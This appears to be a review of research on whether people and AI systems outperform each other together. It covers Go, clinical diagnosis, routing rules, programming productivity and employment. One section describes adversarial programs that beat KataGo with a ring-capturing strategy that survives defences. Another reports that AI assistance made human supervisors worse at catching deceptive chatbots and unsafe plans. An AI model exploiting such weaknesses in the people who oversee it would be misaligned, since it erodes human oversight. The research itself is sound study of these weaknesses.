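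*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, by Shin, Kim and colleagues, tested whether this happened to professionals generally, using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to estimate the chance of winning after each of the first 60 moves of a game. If KataGo's best move would give a player a 54% chance and the player's own move gave 51%, the player's move scored 100 − (54 − 51) = 97.

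The quality of professional play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points each. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so over those moves each gives away roughly 18 percentage points less in total.

Players also began to try new ideas earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in their records of earlier games. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were about 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and familiar moves by 0.60. The study cannot show that the greater novelty caused the better play.

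Shin and colleagues' results suggest that the professionals had learned ideas they could apply to new positions, although memorising the programs' moves could still explain part of their improvement. When the researchers removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, and by that point almost every game has reached a position nobody could have memorised. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations.

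The study's main weakness is that it used a Go program, KataGo, to score the players' moves. If players learned to favor the moves that programs rate highly, their scores would rise for that reason alone. But KataGo is so much stronger than people that its evaluation of a human move is usually informative. The researchers also had no group of professionals without access to the new programs, so they had to compare earlier and later games. Scores had been flat for a long time before 2016, so the later rise is unlikely to be a coincidence.

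Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2022), studied how professional Go changed after the release of a strong program that players could use themselves. AlphaGo's matches had given professionals a limited number of games to study, but with their own program they could investigate any position. Across 749,190 moves, play improved, particularly early in the game. Professionals made fewer and smaller errors, and their moves matched the program's more often. Younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than stronger ones.

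These players kept the benefit in games they played without computer help. They were still far weaker than the programs, so this was learning rather than synergy. The learning also depended on the players continuing to practise a task that computers already did better.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find positions that KataGo handled badly. Their first attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer play. It led KataGo to pass, ending the game, while some hopeless enemy stones were still on the board, and those stones kept the territory around them from counting for KataGo. Go players objected that no person would count this as a real win.

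The next attack did not depend on the scoring rules. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program made a small, safe group and let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo kept playing elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring, although a decent amateur would have seen the danger. The attack won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

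Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy from the attacking program's games. In early 2023 he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The attacking program had found a weakness that people had not noticed in years of playing against programs like KataGo.

KataGo's high average strength had hidden the fact that it played one type of position worse than a club player. Such positions are rare in normal games, but an opponent who knows about them can create them deliberately. A person supervising KataGo could in principle have overridden it and saved the ring of stones, but only after recognising the position as one of Meehl's "broken leg" exceptions.

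KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training, which helped against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. They then trained fresh attackers against each defended program. These attackers won more than three-quarters of their games against all three programs, mostly with new versions of the ring.

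## Experiments on whether a person and a computer beat the better of the two, 2019–2026

KataGo's weakness against rings of stones was a rare exception in Go, where people had almost nothing to add to what computers could do. On many other tasks, people and computers each still avoided many of the other's mistakes. A pair therefore had a real chance of doing better than either alone, but in most experiments that tested this, it did not.

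### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well the person performed alone, the computer alone and the two together. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

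One experiment may measure the percentage of correct answers and another the error in a price, so the researchers converted every result to *Hedges' g*. *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 marks.

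Pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). That is 6.4 marks on the 10-mark scale, enough to lift an average person above about 74% of those working alone. But pairs trailed the better of the two partners by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39), or 2.3 marks. On average, pairing therefore amplified people's performance but produced no synergy.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Pairs beat people working alone by 0.46 in experiments where people outscored the computer. Where the computer outscored people, pairs scored 0.54 below the computer, although the computer also helped people most in these experiments.

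The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, pairs trailed the better partner by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, pairs beat the better partner by 0.19. That lead could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, people can supply ideas while the computer does the routine filling-in. In most decision tasks, by contrast, both partners produced a complete answer and the person then had to pick one.

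Researchers had put much effort into having the computer explain its answers or state its confidence. Neither made a detectable difference on average.

These averages come from tasks that researchers chose to study, which may not resemble ordinary work. The review also left out tasks that a person or a computer cannot do alone, and those tasks might favour pairs.

### When overrides pay

The result changes sign when the computer is the stronger partner, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect this is because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the computer. A formal result by Campagner and colleagues lets us state exactly what those people have to get right.

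As in the X-ray example, suppose the pair accepts every answer on which the person and the computer agree. Only overrides then separate its score from the computer's:

- pair's score = computer's score + right overrides − wrong overrides

The same reasoning works from the person's side. Call it a *switch* when the person drops their own answer for the computer's:

- pair's score = person's score + right switches − wrong switches

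Synergy requires the pair to beat both partners, so both overrides and switches must be right more often than they are wrong. If the computer is the more accurate partner, a pair that beats it also beats the person, so it is enough for overrides to be right more often than wrong.

If the computer reads 80 of the 100 X-rays correctly, a doctor who makes 4 right overrides and 2 wrong ones raises the score to 82. A doctor who makes 8 right overrides and 10 wrong ones catches twice as many of the computer's mistakes but lowers the score to 78.

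The requirement is hard to meet. The doctor and the computer disagree on 34 X-rays, and the doctor is right on only 12 of them. A doctor who overrode the computer at random on some of those 34 would be right about 35% of the time and would do worse than the computer alone. To do better, the doctor needs some sign that the computer is wrong about a particular X-ray, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example.

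If the doctor were the more accurate partner, the switches would have to pass the same test, which is just as hard in theory. But in practice, the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. People who keep most of their own answers score close to what they would score alone. A few well-chosen switches are therefore enough for synergy if they are the stronger partner, but if they are the weaker one, they must give up many answers just to match the computer. This could produce the change of sign even if strong and weak people were equally good at knowing when to trust the computer.

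### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues checked their condition against seven medical studies. In each one, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the computer's answer, and then made a final decision. Five studies used a simulated AI system, and the other two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used real ones.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Computer alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
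|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Only the last three studies found synergy. In those three, the clinicians were more accurate than the computer and most of their overrides were right. In the other four, the computer was more accurate and most overrides were wrong. Switches to the computer's answer were right more often than wrong in all seven, so the overrides account for the different results.

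The assumption that pairs accept every shared answer does not hold in the spinal X-ray study. Clinicians changed a right answer they shared with the computer to a wrong one 16 times, and a shared wrong answer to a right one 10 times, for a net loss of 6 correct decisions. Their overrides gained 36, which left them 30 ahead of the computer. To beat both the computer and the person alone, a pair's net gain from overrides and its net gain from switches must each exceed its net loss from changing shared answers. This study had the largest gain but the fewest decisions, with 288 on 12 images.

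In the four failures, by Campagner and colleagues' count, clinicians stuck to a wrong answer 1,339 times when the computer was right, and gave up a right answer for the computer's wrong one 169 times. They kept their own answer in 74% of disagreements, though it was right in only 37% of them. The answers they kept were right 43% of the time, so they had some sense of when the computer was wrong, but not enough to justify overruling it so often. This seems to be a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe in these studies, in which a strong computer discourages people from correcting it.

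### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose accuracy by mistaking the computer's answer for independent evidence, as the radiologists in the 2023 chest X-ray experiment did. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out how this mistake affects a pair's performance as the computer improves.

In the model, a person and a computer each estimate an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence. The *overlap* is the share of the computer's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but ignores the overlap and so counts the shared evidence twice.

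The model measures reliability by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors. For a simple case, give both the person's evidence and the background knowledge that everyone shares a precision of 1, and call the computer's precision *c*. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1/2
- computer alone: 1/(1 + *c*)
- person with the computer: 1/(2 + *c*) + 2 × overlap × *c*/(2 + *c*)²

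The last term is the amount the overlap adds to the pair's error. If the computer is exactly as good as the person (*c* = 1), each has an error of 0.5 alone. The pair's error is 0.467 with an overlap of 60%, which is synergy, but 0.511 with an overlap of 80%, which is worse than either alone.

As the computer's precision rises, it may cross two thresholds. Above one, it improves the person's estimate. Above the other, it does better alone than the person does with its help. Synergy is possible only if the computer becomes useful as an aid before it becomes better used alone. The formulas give these thresholds for the simple case:

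| Overlap | Precision above which the computer helps the person | Precision above which the computer does better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an overlap of 25%, a computer can be more than twice as precise as the person and still do better with the person than alone. With an overlap of 70%, the pair beats the better of the two only if they are almost equally good. At 75% and above, the pair never does, and it is best to use whichever of the two is better alone.

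Separate evidence can be very valuable, as a medical example from Amin and colleagues shows. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a computer each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag it from unrelated evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

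In this model, a computer that keeps improving always ends up doing better alone than with a person. This holds only if the person never learns to allow for the overlap. Someone who combined the evidence correctly could never do worse with the computer's answer than without it, and would keep adding something as long as they had evidence that the computer lacked. The model also assumes that the overlap stays about the same as computers improve, because they draw more evidence from a fixed pool. A new sensor or access to patients' records could change the overlap. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to future work.

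### Letting a rule choose

If people are bad at judging when to override the computer, a rule could decide whose answer to use, which engineers call *routing*. A simple rule uses the computer's answer when its stated confidence is above some threshold and the person's answer otherwise. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg that a rule based only on each partner's overall accuracy cannot generally produce synergy, so a good rule needs information about the individual case.

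Xu and colleagues used rules based on confidence to assign questions to people or to a language model, and gained 0.4 points over the model alone. They set the confidence thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Because the model was much more accurate than the people, the rules gave it 93–99% of the questions. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so the rules could not use it to identify the questions that needed a person. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so it does not rule out a real benefit.

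Routing did somewhat better on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. On those questions, combining the model with individual participants' answers beat both the model and the people by a statistically significant margin. When majority votes replaced individual answers, the advantage was no longer significant.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test on tasks where people had more to contribute. They assembled 3,957 questions like those that arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether a plan is unsafe or whether a chatbot is lying. They kept only sets of questions on which a model had scored below 70% in a trial, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that models do well. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, and took the most common answer among three people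 as the human answer.

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet, a language model by Anthropic, on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect choice between their answers would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, the best-of-two ceiling. A second language model would have been a less useful partner than people. On the questions kept back for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have scored 74.9%, because the two models tended to make the same mistakes. A perfect choice between people and either model would have scored at least 78.1%.

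The routing rules achieved almost none of this potential. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing. For each one, they reported the rule that did best on the test questions, which overstates the rules' performance. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

Confidence was too weak a signal for a rule that has to tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer by Sonnet are picked at random, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For people, the level of agreement among the three raters picked out the right answer 64% of the time. Adjusting the confidence scores so that, for example, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time did not solve the problem, because well-adjusted scores can still be poor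 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A person and a computer can also each do part of a task, instead of dividing the questions between them. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned parts of a task to each in advance. The average gain in those 3 was small and could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues had their model split each question it was least confident about into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding, but fell by almost 42 on graduate-level science. Each figure is based on few questions. There was no gain in detecting deception, apparently because the model split up the wrong problem. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation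 was behaving deceptively.

### How help makes people repeat the computer's mistakes

A computer's advice can raise a person's score while making that person less useful as a check on the computer. Suppose the doctor in the X-ray example sees the computer's answer before deciding. The doctor adopts it on 12 of the 22 X-rays that only the computer had right, but also on 5 of the 12 that only the doctor had right. The doctor's score rises from 70 to 77. But the doctor is now right on only 7 of the X-rays the computer gets wrong, down from 12, so the highest score possible from choosing between their answers falls from 92 to 87.

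Shi and colleagues observed this pattern. In one version of their test, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument for it. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. By the arithmetic used above, that lowers the ceiling from 78.0% to about 72.4%. In another version, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans, which human supervisors are meant to catch.

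The researchers caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. The models that assisted people also had no web search, while the versions used for comparison had it on two of the eight question sets.

Xu and colleagues found a related imbalance when people saw their model's two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, people with this help scored 38.3%, against 37.7% for the model alone. This is weak evidence of synergy, because the lead amounts to less than one question and most of the improvement came from people accepting right answers rather than correcting wrong ones.

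One likely reason for such *over-reliance*, or following a computer when it is wrong, is that checking an answer takes effort. Xu and colleagues saw people use the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

The order of the suggestions cannot be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues shuffled theirs and hid the model's ranking. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, which is worse than random guessing. Either the model's arguments for its top-ranked answer were more persuasive, or the wrong answers it ranked first also appealed to people.

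Explanations can make people more likely to accept a computer's wrong answer, because a good argument for a wrong answer is harder to reject than the answer alone. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance or even increased it. They also cite a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI system more accurate can make a team perform worse, because people start to rely on the system too much.

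One remedy is to ask for the person's answer before showing the computer's, which at least records what the person thought. The seven clinical studies all did this, and the usual failure in them was the opposite one, with clinicians keeping their wrong answers. The order of the steps may not be the reason, because clinicians also differ from online volunteers in expertise and confidence. Shi and colleagues favour another remedy, showing people the evidence the computer has found but not its verdict. An earlier fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues found that people relied on the computer more appropriately when they saw the evidence without the verdict.

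### An experiment that pairs won

The stock-management experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* did find synergy. Its 69 participants played a game in class in which they ordered stock for three products, one after another. Unsold stock cost money, customers who found the shelf empty bought nothing, and some deliveries came late or never arrived. Each participant handled each product under a different arrangement, in random order. Higher scores mean more profit:

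| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning software alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the planning software | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the planning software | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the software | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People improved on the language model only when they made each decision themselves. When they could only give it general guidance every few periods, they did no better than the model alone.

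The average could have risen without any individual pair achieving synergy, if weak players had copied the model and strong ones had ignored it. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers could not check this directly and instead compared the spread of scores in the two conditions. In a made-up example, the model alone falls short of a certain score, which 60% of people exceed with its help and 20% exceed without it. At least 40% must then have done better with the model than either they or it would have done alone. Using a bound of this kind, the researchers estimated that at least 30–60% of participants achieved synergy, depending on the product.

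It may have helped that the person with planning software and the language model were almost equally good to begin with, since synergy has the most room in the model by Amin and colleagues when the two are nearly equal. It may also have helped that participants had a visible reason to overrule the language model. It sometimes failed to notice that a delivery had been lost, a case much like Meehl's broken leg, and people stepped in at those moments.

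The answers were also quantities, which allow compromise. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that the best-of-two ceiling limits any group that always adopts one member's answer, but a compromise between two quantities can exceed it. If the right order is 100 units, the person's answer is 90 and the computer's is 120, the average of 105 is closer than either. Averaging two probabilities for a yes-or-no question cannot do this, because the truth is 0 or 1 and the average is never closer to it than the better of the two probabilities. The inventory experiment does not establish how much of its gain came from compromise.

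### Learning when to trust the computer

Participants in the inventory game also saw what happened after each order, which was unusual. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and found only 10 in which participants saw the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. By comparison, the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament had run thousands of engine games beforehand.

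Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without such feedback:

| | Pair against the better partner (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments, with feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All experiments, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Computer explained its answers, with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Computer explained its answers, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

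Explanations were associated with worse results when people could not find out whether the computer had been right, and apparently with better results when they could. This might be why explanations made no difference on average in the original review. Feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers, while without it a persuasive explanation just makes them more likely to agree with the computer.

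The evidence for this is still thin. The figure for explanations with feedback rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments designed for the purpose can show whether feedback causes the improvement.

In three studies that had published results for every case, people learned over time to follow a computer that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful clues about when to do so. This learning can bring the person and computer together up to the computer's score. To beat the computer, people also have to learn where it fails, which is hard in jobs where they find out late, or never, whether they were right to override it.

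## Language models at work, 2022–2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers could move beyond short experiments and study language models in ordinary jobs, where a task may take days and have no single right answer. They mostly compared workers with and without the tool, so their results are about whether the models amplify people.

### Why beginners gained most

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large seller of business software. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to different agents at different times. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced ones resolved 30% more. Agents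 with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

The developers had trained the assistant on the conversations of successful agents, so it gave beginners the replies their best colleagues might have written. Those colleagues already knew such replies. If the suggestions would score 70 out of 100, an agent who would score 50 alone could gain 20 points by following them, while one who would score 80 would lose 10. The gains were also largest for moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom meets but which appeared often enough in the training data for the assistant to learn from.

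Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in 2023 when they gave people ChatGPT for professional writing tasks. People finished faster, and the weaker writers benefited most. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the same pattern among management consultants using GPT-4, but only on tasks the model did well. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

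*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, offers an explanation for the two results. AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers when it supplies expertise the weak ones lack, or when its output on the task is reliably good. It does harm when users have to judge which output to accept. A model's text is just as fluent when it is wrong, and of two tasks that look equally hard to a person, one may be easy for the model and the other too hard. The consultants therefore had little warning that they had moved from tasks the model could do to tasks it couldn't, which made over-reliance likely.

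Checking matters a great deal in programming, where experienced people seem to benefit more from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. The less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to the experienced ones.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

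Early trials with programmers were encouraging. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 96 Google engineers, estimated that AI made them about 21% faster on a complex task, though with a wide margin of error. But everyone in the trial worked on a task the researchers had set.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, each taking about two hours, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features,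 and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still thought AI had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI. Some said that using it took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

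Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons why AI slowed the developers down. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and they relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers reported that AI worked poorly on code of that size. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The study was too small to test these causes separately, and the researchers warned that people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI.

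### When people refuse to work without the tool

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

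METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

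A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the result. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five, so it would cut the total from 20 hours to 11, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the five tasks with the 80% saving out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%. The coin flip cannot correct this because it covers only the tasks the developer submits.

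Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI. If those were the longest, the tasks finished without AI would look misleadingly quick. Others worked on something else while AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) completed a task, then struggled to say how long the task had taken them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimated an average speedup of 6% across the whole sample, or 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. The second trial is reasonable evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 did not last, but it cannot show how much faster developers had become.

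### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

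The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase came from company-wide changes, such as the target itself, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. This gave their preferred estimate of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and continued to rise with use, which may be why short trials find smaller gains.

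Two stricter methods compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI. They gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time. Nobody assigned AI at random, so the size of the gain remains uncertain.

Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Larger pull requests don't rule out splitting, because AI can write longer code that does the same thing. In the 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI. The mix of work is more reassuring, because new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, while maintenance kept pace with the total.

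The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits the METR trial, whose developers worked on old and very large projects.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by automating the checks. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

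### Why faster coding produces few extra products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how AI affects both the code programmers write and the software they release. They combined records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on each developer's use of AI. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the versions intended for users.

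A release involves much more than coding. Suppose it takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, testing and reviewing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the whole release takes 77, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 56%. Licklider's working day had the same limit, because faster preparation did not shorten the thinking.

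This arithmetic assumes that people can move freely from coding to the other steps. If reviewers have no spare time and nobody can help them, faster coding only lengthens their queue. The arithmetic also doesn't account for all the extra commits. Commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so each release had more than twice as many commits. Some of the code may sit in unfinished projects. Releases may also have become larger, in which case counting them understates the gain.

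Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes each a very poor substitute for the other. For the firm in the earlier example, with 10 units each of machine and human effort, doubling the machine's effectiveness would raise output from 10 to only 12.1, and even an infinitely effective machine would raise it to only 12.6. Under these conditions, human effort is a strong economic complement to AI. But the estimate describes how firms worked at the time, and firms can change how they work. When the company that He and colleagues studied ran short of reviewers, it gave much of the reviewing to AI.

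More products would not necessarily mean more use either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four app marketplaces, but total usage did not rise. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may take users from another.

Workers may also choose less valuable tasks when those tasks become easy. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the effect of AI. At the median, they reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in an afternoon instead of a week, even though the display hardly matters to the project. Without AI, the researcher would have skipped the display and worked on something more important.

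Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the developers in its first trial had overestimated their own gains by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Studies of office work don't show whether a model can help with physical skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models of the time.

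Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been or multiplying it by 2.6.

On measures of partial progress, people with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped.

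The models did well on biology tests at the time, so the modest result suggests that answering questions about a procedure is much easier than guiding a beginner through it. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Unlike the METR developers, participants became less impressed with the models as the weeks passed. The trial does not show how much the models of 2026 would help.

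### Beginners' jobs

As with the insurance clerks, a tool that makes beginners more productive could lead firms to hire more of them or fewer. The support-centre study had no data on hiring or wages, so it could not show which.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for 3.5–5 million American employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and it grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

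Among people aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay did not account for the adjustment.

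Young workers' employment fell in customer service and other occupations exposed to AI, while older workers' employment stayed relatively stable or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. A tool can therefore amplify beginners the most in an occupation that then employs fewer of them. The payroll data do not establish that the tool reduced hiring.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. Remote work is another candidate, because many exposed jobs can be done from home and firms may find it harder to train beginners at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding other features of the occupations constant:

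| Feature held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
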